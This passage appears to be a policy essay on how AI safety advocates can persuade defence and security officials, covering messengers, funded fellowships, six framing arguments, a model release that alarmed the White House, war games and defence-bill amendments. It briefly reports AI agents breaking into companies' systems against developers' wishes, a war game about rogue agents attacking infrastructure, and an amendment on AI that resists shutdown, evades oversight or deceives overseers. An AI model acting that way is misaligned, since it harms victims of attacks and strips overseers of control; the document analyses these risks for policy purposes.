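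Agreeing also creates more work and risk for an official than for a backbencher. A backbencher who signs a statement may get some publicity and does not have to implement anything. Someone in a defence ministry who agrees to a new test has to find the money, tell a project manager to wait and defend the decision if the project falls behind. Serving officials can also rarely endorse a campaign in public, so anyone lobbying them can't rely on public endorsements, ControlAI's main measure of success. Lord Browne of Ladyton backs ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, but he is a former defence secretary.

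Many security professionals may already agree with AI safety advocates in private. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, an anonymous survey of current and former national security professionals. In it, 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Among the 42 who answered questions on cybersecurity, 93% favoured mandatory rules. The think tank noted that few such people were calling for regulation in public. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, and the respondents may be more worried than the people who now run the agencies. If they are at all typical, many officials need something they can do about the danger without wrecking their careers, rather than another briefing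 on it.

Even in Britain, support in Parliament has not brought ControlAI much access to ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, although the group did brief the prime minister's office. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported that in December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians were calling for binding rules, while the government maintained that existing ones were sufficient. A backbench supporter has since introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted, but such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

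García Martínez also posted the 2025 account on a web forum under the name leticiagarcia (2025). A reader asked how to deal with AI development in the defence sector, which tends to be secret. García Martínez answered several other readers' questions but not that one.

### Choosing a messenger

Researchers can explain how a model failed and what engineers tried to do about it, though military officials may reasonably question what a computer scientist knows about operations. García Martínez, who doubted that a campaigner's word would be enough, showed parliamentarians a list of scientists and company heads who had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The parliamentarians paid attention to the explanation that followed because the list included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists. Universities can also offer a more neutral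 setting. In 2023, 28 congressional staff, including some from committees on foreign affairs and strategic trade with China, attended a three-day AI workshop at Stanford, according to Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023).

Company staff know about systems that nobody outside has seen, but listeners know that these staff have a commercial interest. Some parliamentarians suspected that the warnings were a way to attract investment. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey complained that policymakers depended on industry voices and could not check them independently. García Martínez answers the suspicion about commercial motives by pointing to employees who were willing to give up valuable shares to speak out. One of these employees would be a better messenger for an advocate than a company's head of government relations.

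Retired officers and former officials understand how the department works and may have friends there. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, also wants the United States to dominate its competition with China, so hawkish officials cannot easily dismiss him as someone who would let China win.

The Center for AI Safety has invested in this kind of messenger. In June 2026 it set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington under Isaac Harris, who spent 23 years in the Navy, commanded a warship and later advised the defence secretary on China and technology security. The chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, once served as acting commerce secretary, according to the center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). The institute's fellows include Nicholas Wissel, a former destroyer captain. In *For AI Researchers*, the institute describes its work as "translation, not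 lobbying" and promises independent analysis meant to outlast any one administration.

The Frontier Security Institute has its own leadership and editorial standards, but it is funded by an AI safety group, and officials who distrust such groups will notice. Messengers whom an agency trusts may also tell it only what it already wants to hear. The institute's first projects cover securing models, how military users test and operate them, and AI's effect on geopolitical stability. At the launch, Harris warned that national security bodies risked "falling behind" the AI companies. An agency in a hurry can readily agree with all of that. Better testing would make AI safer, but it remains to be seen whether the institute will ever advise the Pentagon to wait.

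Nobody seems to have compared these messengers on the same officials, so choosing between them means judging why an official is unreceptive. An official who distrusts the safety movement is more likely to listen to a former colleague, while one who doubts a test result should meet the person who ran the test. Sending two people, as ControlAI does, makes it possible to do both. García Martínez also recommends admitting when a question is outside one's expertise, as a retired officer should when asked how a language model works.

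### Working from inside

Because briefings give officials only a short time with an expert, some funders have instead paid for people with technical knowledge to work in government. A fellowship typically places someone in an office for a year or two. In a secondment, an employer lends a staff member and often keeps paying their salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies.

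The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the largest programme tied to the AI safety movement, which trains specialists in AI and biotechnology. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's interview *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to possible hosts until both sides find a match, and Horizon funds the placement. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, deliberately close to the pay for a permanent government job. TechCongress, an older programme, places technologists in Congress.

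Horizon fellows have worked in the agencies that advocates find hardest to enter. A recent recruitment notice on a Rutgers careers site lists the Department of War and the White House among past hosts. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) mentions DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

Government is short of AI specialists. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, says that less than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. An office with no technical staff has to take either the advocate's or the vendor's claims on trust. A specialist on staff can check both, and may end up disagreeing with the advocate.

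Advocates can also work through policy research institutes, which agencies already ask for analysis. The best-known is RAND, which has long-standing ties to the military. In October 2023 its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had contributed to new export controls and to a major executive action due from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Biden signed his AI order that month. Matheny's claim alone does not show how much of the policy came from RAND, and an institute that has helped one president may have to win back the next one's confidence.

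### The dispute over funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with links to OpenAI and Anthropic, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. According to a summary in Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), the three senators leading the work on AI for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments.

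The critics had two main complaints. They saw a conflict of interest in letting a foundation pay for staff who might write rules affecting companies it was tied to. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The critics also feared that attention to AI's long-term dangers would distract Congress from more immediate rules to restrain technology companies.

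Lazzaro called the influence covert. Open Philanthropy (2022) publicly lists a grant of $2,869,940 for that year's fellows on its website, but a voter who called a senator's office would have had little reason to suspect that an outside foundation was paying its AI adviser.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had operated independently of the foundation from the start, took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Zwetsloot added that former employees of AI companies were sometimes quite critical of those companies. This is a good answer to the charge that the funder gave fellows instructions, but a weaker one to a concern about selection. Open Philanthropy said the original programme sought people with an interest or expertise in "the long-term societal impacts of AI". A group chosen partly on that basis may lean towards long-term risks without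 instructions.

The Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, returned to the subject after Trump took office, this time focusing on limits on chip exports to China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped write it. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called such arrangements a conflict of interest. Horizon said host offices decided what fellows worked on and that it did not screen applicants for their beliefs. A source close to the organisation said some fellows were sceptical of both export controls and the movement behind their funding. Some have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

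Both sides may be right about different fellows. Fellows work for their hosts, so advocates can send them any briefing that other staff could receive. Asking them to promote a funder's proposal, or to pass on what they learn in the office, would prove the critics right.

### Turnover since 2025 and the search for results

Placements depend on the officials who offer them, and if one leaves, the successor may have no use for the specialist. CAISI's loss of two directors in 2026 must have made it harder for technical recruits there to get work approved. The federal staff cuts of 2025 presumably closed some openings and created vacancies elsewhere, but there seems to be no public count of fellows who left or lost their posts.

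The Horizon programme was still recruiting in July 2026. The Examiner counted placements in nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones, so the programme's association with a Biden-era controversy did not shut it out of the governing party. Those totals may include fellows placed before Trump's return, however. They also cover only Congress, where each member hires independently, whereas fellows in the Pentagon work under leaders who have promised to remove people who block their AI plans.

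Evaluators have mostly measured fellows' careers. Founders Pledge interviewed fellows and others in Washington, and found that Horizon had placed more than 50 people and that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. More recently, Horizon reported in a notice at Binghamton University that over 90% of alumni move into full-time policy and government jobs. Since the programme selects people who want such jobs, many might have found one anyway. Founders Pledge considered it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

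Neither figure measures changes in policy. One achievement Zwetsloot mentioned in 2023 was a fellow's help in running the government's free COVID test and mask programme, which was useful but unrelated to frontier AI. A better evaluation would follow similar offices with and without a fellow, and compare the questions they asked suppliers, the tests they required and the wording they adopted. It would also have to count the cases in which a fellow gave sound advice and a superior ignored it.

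## Choosing the argument and the evidence

### Whether to raise the subject at all

An advocate in a meeting must decide how much to say about AGI. Beall recalls that some people in the field used to avoid the subject with Washington, calling it an "info hazard", or information that does harm by spreading. They feared that a general who learned that AGI could decide a war would want to get it first. The Pentagon would then fund a crash programme, China would notice and start its own, and neither would wait for safety research. A related worry draws on Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining in the nuclear age. If the Pentagon visibly cares about preventing some disaster, a rival can demand concessions by threatening to cause it. Beall thinks governments might one day threaten to release an AI that nobody controls.

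Staying silent also has a downside, because officials will still hear about AGI from companies that sell AI and from reports on China. In 2018, while working at the Pentagon, Beall noticed a popular book on machine learning, *The Master Algorithm*, behind Xi Jinping during a New Year's speech and took it as a sign of Chinese ambitions. The military's interest in AI therefore did not depend on the safety movement. By 2026 the Pentagon had a strategy built around speed, so the case for silence was largely out of date.

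Some advocates now make a narrower claim, that the most dangerous situation is one in which officials have grasped that AGI could win wars but not that its owner might lose control of it. A government that pays little attention to AGI may still slow it down by accident, for instance through rules that respond to public anger about jobs or deepfakes. One that understands AGI thoroughly may conclude that nobody could control a superintelligence, and seek an agreement with its rivals. If these advocates are right, a briefing that persuades officials only of AGI's military value could do harm.

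*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Over six runs, players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Both groups took AGI seriously but disagreed about which danger was greater. The players may have held these views before the exercise, though, and it does not show that a briefing could move anyone from one group to the other.

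Advocates should use the same meeting to explain both AI's power and the risk of losing control of it. An official who has time for only one of these points will probably remember AI's power, because it makes AI resemble a weapon.

### Six arguments and what each one supports

Advocates have tried at least six arguments on security officials. Each makes some policies easier to defend and others harder.

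| Argument | Policies it supports | Policies it undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers need reliable tools | Testing for each military use, limits on failure rates | Limits on developing more capable models |
| Rivals may steal or sabotage models | Secure data centres, staff vetting, export controls | Open release of models, joint research with China, some outside audits |
| There are two races | Fast military adoption, alignment research, a treaty on AGI | A general slowdown in AI |
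| A bid for superintelligence invites attack | Monitoring of rival projects, verification, restraint | A secret national project to build superintelligence |
| Government must be ready for a crisis | Monitoring, incident reports, response plans | Strict limits before any harm has occurred |
| AI could cause human extinction | A halt to the most dangerous development, a treaty, licensing | Reliance on voluntary measures, a race to AGI |

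The argument about reliable tools is the easiest for a defence department to accept, and official policy already calls for "steerable" and "controllable" systems. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, give an engineering version of this argument. They explain that military engineers check that a system meets its specification and that it does its job where people will use it, without unacceptable risk. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a model's score on a set of puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can help to choose targets.

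Engineers also put numbers on reliability. On one standard scale, a system at the lowest level may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and a system at the highest level 0.001% to 0.01%. Over 10,000 uses, that means as many as 1,000 failures at the lowest level and at most one at the highest. A commander can see why that matters without believing anything about AGI. Advocates can also quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations. But the reliability argument does not cover a dangerous model that a company keeps to itself, and if a model passes the tests, the department has a reason to deploy it faster.

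Intelligence officers are familiar with theft and sabotage. Beall wants security rules for AI companies modelled on those for defence contractors, and checks on who rents computing power from American cloud providers. He also expects rivals to build cyber weapons that corrupt models during training. Khlaaf and West add that military models often share data and parameters with commercial ones, so tampering with the commercial version may compromise the military one. These concerns overlap with AI safety. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But a company can also cite security as a reason to keep independent testers out, and protecting a model from theft does not prevent it from misbehaving when its owner uses it.

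A hawk can support restraint without sounding soft by separating, as Beall does, the race with China from the race to AGI. To compete with China, he wants to use AI to help make the defence department "twice as lethal at half the cost" and to sell American AI around the world. On AGI, he proposes a "grand bargain" with China and a treaty, because nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI that people can reliably steer. He would consider nationalising AGI development if it threatened the constitutional order.

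The two races are hard to separate in practice because the same companies, chips and models serve both. A model that writes better software for the Air Force can also help its developer build a more capable successor. Beall also wants to cut off China's access to American chips and research, which might give Washington leverage in treaty talks or might convince Beijing that the talks were a trick. Anyone using this argument needs to say where one race ends and the other begins, perhaps by naming a kind of training a treaty would cover and the military uses it would still allow.

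The deterrence argument sounds more natural in the Pentagon than any of the others. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, developed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper argues that a state would see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival, so it would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. Governments that expect sabotage should therefore hold back from seeking sole control. This form of deterrence requires no trust between the two sides, and the paper calls it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

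Deterrence also requires each government to be able to detect the other's project and disable it, and to be willing to risk a war over it. An official who doubts any of these may draw the opposite conclusion and decide to race. Militaries also usually respond to a threat of sabotage by defending the target, and putting a data centre under a mountain weakens the deterrent. Beall calls proposals to bomb data centres irresponsible, but he too expects that governments may be tempted to attack, so he asks for missile defence and plans against commando raids. An advocate who raises deterrence to encourage restraint could instead persuade officials to spend more on defence.

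Arguing for crisis preparedness is less risky. Egan, Michaels and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* with the Trump administration in mind. They quote the president saying of AI, "We want to have rules, but they have to be smart." They warn that a disaster could do to American AI what Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power, so preparing for one protects the industry. They ask for better monitoring of AI, policies that can change quickly and practised responses to incidents.

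The most far-reaching recommendation comes from Egan and colleagues, who want the White House science office to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary measures prove inadequate. Whittlestone similarly advises drafting rules that are politically impossible now, so that they are ready when interest returns. The weakness of this argument is that officials may conclude they can deal with AI after something goes wrong. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players had to respond to rogue AI agents that had spread around the world, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

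A direct warning of extinction is the only one of the six arguments that leads straight to slowing or stopping AI development. It has persuaded many British parliamentarians, and some hawks use it too. Beall told an audience that once a superintelligence escapes, "no army can defeat it, no firewall can contain it". Giving this warning in Washington became much riskier in September 2026, when Trump dismissed claims that AI could wipe out humanity as a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). The administration also attacked effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, for promoting "doom", as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. An official who repeats the warning may now seem to be siding with the president's critics.

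It still seems wrong for advocates to hide a concern about extinction. Officials who later learn that this was their visitor's main concern may distrust everything else they heard. The warning is most useful with people who can influence whether companies build a system at all, such as White House staff. The manager of a drone programme has no say in that, but can require a failure rate.

### Safety, security and the choice of words

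Most of these arguments recast a safety problem as a security problem. Securitisation theory, developed in the 1990s by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars associated with Copenhagen, is the standard account of what happens then. In this theory, calling something a security threat is a "speech act", meaning that the words change the situation as well as describing it. Someone with authority declares that the survival of something valued, usually the state, is under threat. If the audience agrees, measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as secrecy or emergency powers, become acceptable.

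The audience can also reject the argument. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives the example of American warnings about Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware. European firms with money at stake and good experience of the equipment may not accept that it is a threat.

The effect of a security argument depends largely on whether officials come to see AI itself or China as the threat. Emergency measures against AI might include stopping a dangerous project, while measures against China are more likely to include building the same project faster. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) accuses the Trump administration of the second response, arguing that once it has made American technological primacy a matter of national security, it can present any slowdown as strategically dangerous. Advocates who use the language of security cannot count on controlling which threat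 officials take it to mean.

The American debate of the 1950s over banning nuclear tests is a discouraging precedent. A reader of Leicht's essay cited a history of that debate, which found that scientists with moral objections had to support the nuclear deterrent to have any influence. Equally qualified scientists then disputed whether a ban was feasible, and the public became less inclined to see scientists as objective.

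Leicht doubted that a new name would work without a new agenda, and pointed out that advocates had already added secure data centres and strict export controls to their proposals by early 2025 but were still associated with Biden. A real change would require them to give up some of their current positions. If they still object to an arms race, for example, they are using the new name to promise something they do not intend to deliver.

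Whittlestone's condition is less demanding. Advocates can keep their whole agenda as long as each proposal they bring to an official genuinely serves the government's own goal. One test is whether the agency would still benefit from the proposal if the risk of catastrophe turned out to be zero. Preparing hospitals and power companies for cyberattacks passes easily, but a rule that delays every new model by six months fails, and calling that rule a way to beat China would be dishonest.

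The history of the American testing institute mostly supports Leicht. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes his complaint that people had used "censorship and regulations" "under the guise of national security". So he was already suspicious of safety rules that borrowed security language. The office survived with a narrower job, testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. Britain renamed its institute too, adding the word "security". In the American case, the agenda changed along with the name, as Leicht said it would have to.

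Khlaaf and West have a deeper objection, which is that AI companies and AI safety organisations alike have used talk of an arms race and of existential risk to replace strict old standards with vague new ones. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should measure risks and society should decide how much to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He did so during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry with China is no excuse for having no limit.

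Khlaaf and West attribute part of the damage to words that have changed meaning. A safety case is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies now use the term for arguments that a model will not undermine its overseers or cause a large catastrophe, often without saying what probability of failure they would accept. A military buyer who sees the term may assume that the engineering work has been done. Khlaaf and West also blame the newer meaning of "safety" for Vance's speech in Paris, in which he scorned hand-wringing about safety and almost immediately praised "reliable power plants," which are reliable largely because of safety engineering.

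Khlaaf and West are right that testing whether a model can design a weapon doesn't show whether it can safely control one. But the older methods have trouble with AI too. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days, testers would have to run about 1,000 trials a day for each application. That is feasible in automated simulations but not in field tests. Khlaaf and West also treated loss of control as speculative in April 2025, but AI agents have since broken into other companies' systems against their developers' wishes.

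Advocates can answer much of the criticism by treating the safety of military systems and loss of control as separate subjects. They can discuss a military system's safety in engineers' terms, specifying its use and an acceptable failure rate, and use the term "loss of control" when that is what they mean.

### How Mythos changed officials' minds

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND asked lawmakers what the government would do if a company announced an AI equivalent to a million of the best human programmers. He said the consequences for national security would be profound, according to The Washington Times (2025). The White House continued to dismantle Biden's safety policies, and Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex".

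About a year later, a demonstration succeeded where such warnings had not. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) reports that a White House briefing on the newest AI models helped to alarm Vance. He then told the heads of the largest AI companies on a call that models such as Claude Mythos threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments could not defend. *Axios: Vance, Bessent held AI security talks before Mythos release* (2026) says the call took place a week before Anthropic released Mythos to a limited group of firms, so Vance was already worried before the public announcement. Anthropic told The Verge (2026) that it had briefed senior officials on what the model could do but would not name them, so it is unclear whether the company gave the briefing that worried Vance.

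Officials held urgent calls around the clock for days, and one described Mythos as a "red flashing light", according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 to 120 companies. By early May it was considering a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. An order on voluntary review followed in June.

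Mythos had an advantage over any paper about AGI because government specialists could check whether the software flaws it found were real. Officials did not have to accept a theory or trust Anthropic. Platformer reports that the National Security Agency was soon using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft products.

The danger also fell within Bessent's responsibilities. As Treasury secretary, he oversees the stability of the financial system, and he and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of major banks about the danger. The warning gave agencies something useful to do as well. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos, which they could use to find and repair weaknesses before attackers found them. A warning that leads to a new capability is much easier for an agency to accept than one that leads to a delay.

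The evidence does not deserve all the credit. Anthropic had hired a lobbying firm with links to Trump, and it had an interest in showing how powerful its product was. Most of what is known about the private discussions comes from unnamed officials. But The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* reports that the governor of the Bank of England named Mythos as a cybersecurity risk and Canada's finance minister called it an "unknown unknown", reactions that lobbying in Washington can hardly explain.

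Sacks saw the same evidence and was less impressed. "People are treating this like some existential threat," he said, but he thought it was not one as long as everyone used the new tools to improve their defences. Officials who agreed on the danger still disagreed about who should act. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent complained privately that the White House cyber office was moving too slowly. Persuaded officials can also leave. Susie Wiles coordinated the White House's work on AI for eight months, but The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as a former chief of staff.

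### Why the concern settled on cyberattacks

A model that can break into a bank's network may also be able to escape its developer's restrictions. Mythos was therefore also evidence about loss of control, but officials had to make that inference themselves. In their reported remarks, they nearly always described the danger as a person or a foreign government using the model as a weapon.

Cyberattacks involved enemies and victims, and there were agencies whose job was to stop them. Sacks's remedy, giving defenders better tools, also suited the administration because it wanted more AI in use. Loss of control has no equivalent remedy, because giving more agencies access to a model does not make it easier to control. The likely remedies, such as stopping a training run or restricting what a model may do inside the company, conflict with the desire to stay ahead of China.

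A real failure later changed officials' views somewhat, but they can evidently become more worried about AI without wanting less of it. In July 2026, hundreds of coordinated AI agents running on OpenAI's systems were involved in the incident that affected Hugging Face. According to Raw Story, this reportedly deepened the administration's fears about models operating outside human control. The planning it describes still focused mainly on biological weapons and on hostile actors attacking power grids and water systems. Trump remained committed to speed and dismissed the idea of a coordinated slowdown.

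An advocate who wants to use the next incident should be ready to explain its connection to AI safety within days, before others describe it purely as an attack. It would help to show the failure on a system like one the agency uses, let the agency's staff reproduce it, and propose a remedy they have the power to carry out.

### War games and classified tests

War games can also make an unfamiliar danger concrete. RAND's exercises take two hours and need no preparation. Participants play senior members of the National Security Council and advise the president on a crisis that worsens or changes halfway through.

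Smith and colleagues ran their game about rogue AI four times, starting in spring 2025. It opens with a cyberattack of unknown origin that takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The players recognised that the United States could hardly do both. A week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own.

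This finding may be the most useful one for anyone who raises loss of control with a security agency. Officials who do not consider it a possibility could retaliate against the wrong party and lose the partner they need most. The finding also gives intelligence officers the familiar task of quickly finding out who or what caused an attack. The players identified some measures that would make sense whoever or whatever was to blame, including stronger defences for critical infrastructure and a way to isolate compromised data centres. An advocate can propose these without first persuading officials that rogue AI is a real risk.

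Participants in other exercises have made similar requests. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a game about an AI-designed virus. The 119 participants put better biological surveillance and early warning first among the capabilities they needed. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that senior officials in three countries wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis and a way to evaluate models without relying on the developer.

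The format encouraged players to ask for capabilities and plans rather than limits on AI development, because RAND put them in the middle of a crisis and recorded which capabilities and plans they wished they had. Only 17 of the 50 participants in the rogue AI game were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The game's funders included several donors who support AI safety work, though RAND says they had no influence on the findings.

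Classified tests could be more persuasive, because officials can try a model on real systems and compare the result with secret intelligence. The government's classified test covers cyber abilities. No public account seems to describe a classified test for loss of control, which Beall had also wanted, or how officials reacted to one.

RAND's published accounts of these games do not report how much players' opinions changed either. A short questionnaire before and after each session would show whether a two-hour simulated crisis persuades sceptical officials, and a follow-up six months later would show whether the effect lasts.

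## Putting a safety requirement into the annual defence bill

An advocate may persuade an official, but a superior can overrule that official, and a new administration can replace them both. A requirement in law is harder to undo, and for military AI that law is nearly always the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed one every year since 1961, according to Marcia Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A provision that gets into the final text will therefore almost certainly become law, even if it could never have passed as a separate bill. Each act is named after the fiscal year it covers, so the fiscal 2026 act became law in December 2025.

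### Why advocates use the bill

*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that most federal AI legislation passed since late 2022 has been part of the defence bill. The bill has also long carried measures that reach well beyond the armed forces. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) gives the example of the Nunn-Lugar programme, which began as a proposed amendment and helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. More recent acts have stopped the government from using equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and banned AI products from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

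Both parties usually vote for the annual defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2026 bill by 55 votes to 2, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own by 26 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The full Senate passed its bill in October 2025 by 77 to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The act had 1,259 pages, and few of its AI provisions made the news.

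This is close to Leicht's "Secret Congress". Leicht doubted in February 2025 that it would help AI safety, but Congress passed an order to study AGI ten months later. Such an order costs little and doesn't slow anything down, so the doubts may still hold for more demanding measures.

The fiscal 2026 act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption. An advocate who supports the bill to secure one safeguard may also help pass those provisions.

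### From sponsor to Pentagon

A provision needs a sponsor, preferably a member of one of the armed services committees, who can ask the committee's staff to include it. The sponsor then controls the wording and may narrow it or tie it to some other concern.

The committees write their versions in spring and early summer. Text that the leaders include from the start is in the strongest position, because an opponent has to find the votes to remove it. On 8 June 2026 Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, both Democrats, introduced a bill on military AI. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee finished its defence bill two days later, and that the Republican majority had accepted text that largely followed the senators' bill. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat, so the staff had presumably settled most of the text beforehand,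 and an advocate who first called after reading about the bill would have been too late.

Committees often weaken proposals. In this case, the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, and the committee's protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

Advocates can also ask a committee for something smaller. The report that accompanies a bill may direct the department to brief the committee on a subject by a certain date. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes many such requests, on subjects including biological threats and shelf-stable blood. These requests do not have the force of law, but agencies seldom want to annoy the committee that writes their legislation. They also need no floor vote or agreement from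 the other chamber.

Members can still offer amendments on the floor, where the odds are worse. In the House, the Rules Committee decides which ones get a vote. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, submitted amendment number 1,143 in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026) proposed a review of catastrophic risks from military AI, including loss of control. It would also have barred the department from using advanced AI that could resist shutdown, evade oversight or deceive the people in charge of it without human authorisation.

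Foushee's definition of "advanced" covered any model trained with more than 10²³ calculations, a level that OpenAI's GPT-3 passed in 2020. The ban also covered models that might behave this way after a foreseeable modification. Read literally, the ban could have stopped the Pentagon from using any leading model. An amendment like this may start a useful argument, but the Pentagon would fight it at every stage.

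Senior members and staff from the two committees then negotiate a single text, mostly in private. They can merge, reword or cut provisions. In 2025 they dropped an attempt to override state AI laws shortly before the bill passed, and Basumallik and colleagues thought someone might try again in 2026. A few people make these decisions quickly, so an advocate without a contact among them may not learn the result until the text is published.

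The department then has to carry out what remains of the requirement. An NDAA sets policy, but the money comes from separate spending bills, so a new testing duty may go to an office with no one to do the work.

### Austin Carson's three-year campaign

Austin Carson, founder of the Washington non-profit SeedAI, spent about three years trying to get one study into the bill, as he described in a short talk, *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government* (Carson, 2025).

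The idea dates from about 2017, when Carson worked at another think tank and language models were beginning to make recommendations from large streams of data. Carson wanted to know how such a system would perform in a contested environment, where an enemy is actively trying to disrupt it. A military setting is the hardest test of a system's security, so the answer would also be useful outside the military.

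Carson believed a proposal for the NDAA had to be a "rifle shot", meaning a very specific question or mechanism. A new department to look at AI models in general would have been too vague. The question eventually became whether anyone could map the risks when several language models interact on top of a system that helps people make decisions. For example, one model might summarise sensor reports while a second recommends a response. If an enemy feeds false data to the first, the second may base its recommendation on that data, and testing each model separately might not reveal the problem.

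Few people in Congress understood the question at first. Carson's group chose the research agency DARPA to answer it, because DARPA takes on subjects that others neglect. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, agreed to push the proposal in the House, and it almost passed, but then DARPA objected. Carson learned that the agency avoids problems others have already worked on, and that it dislikes being told what to study.

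People did not understand the second attempt either. By the third year, senators had been holding their AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings with experts in 2023, and people had started to think about AI agents. DARPA was still annoyed, so the campaigners gave the task to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) instead. This time the provision became law and called for a report. Carson later learned in conversation that DARPA had meanwhile started its own programme on the subject.

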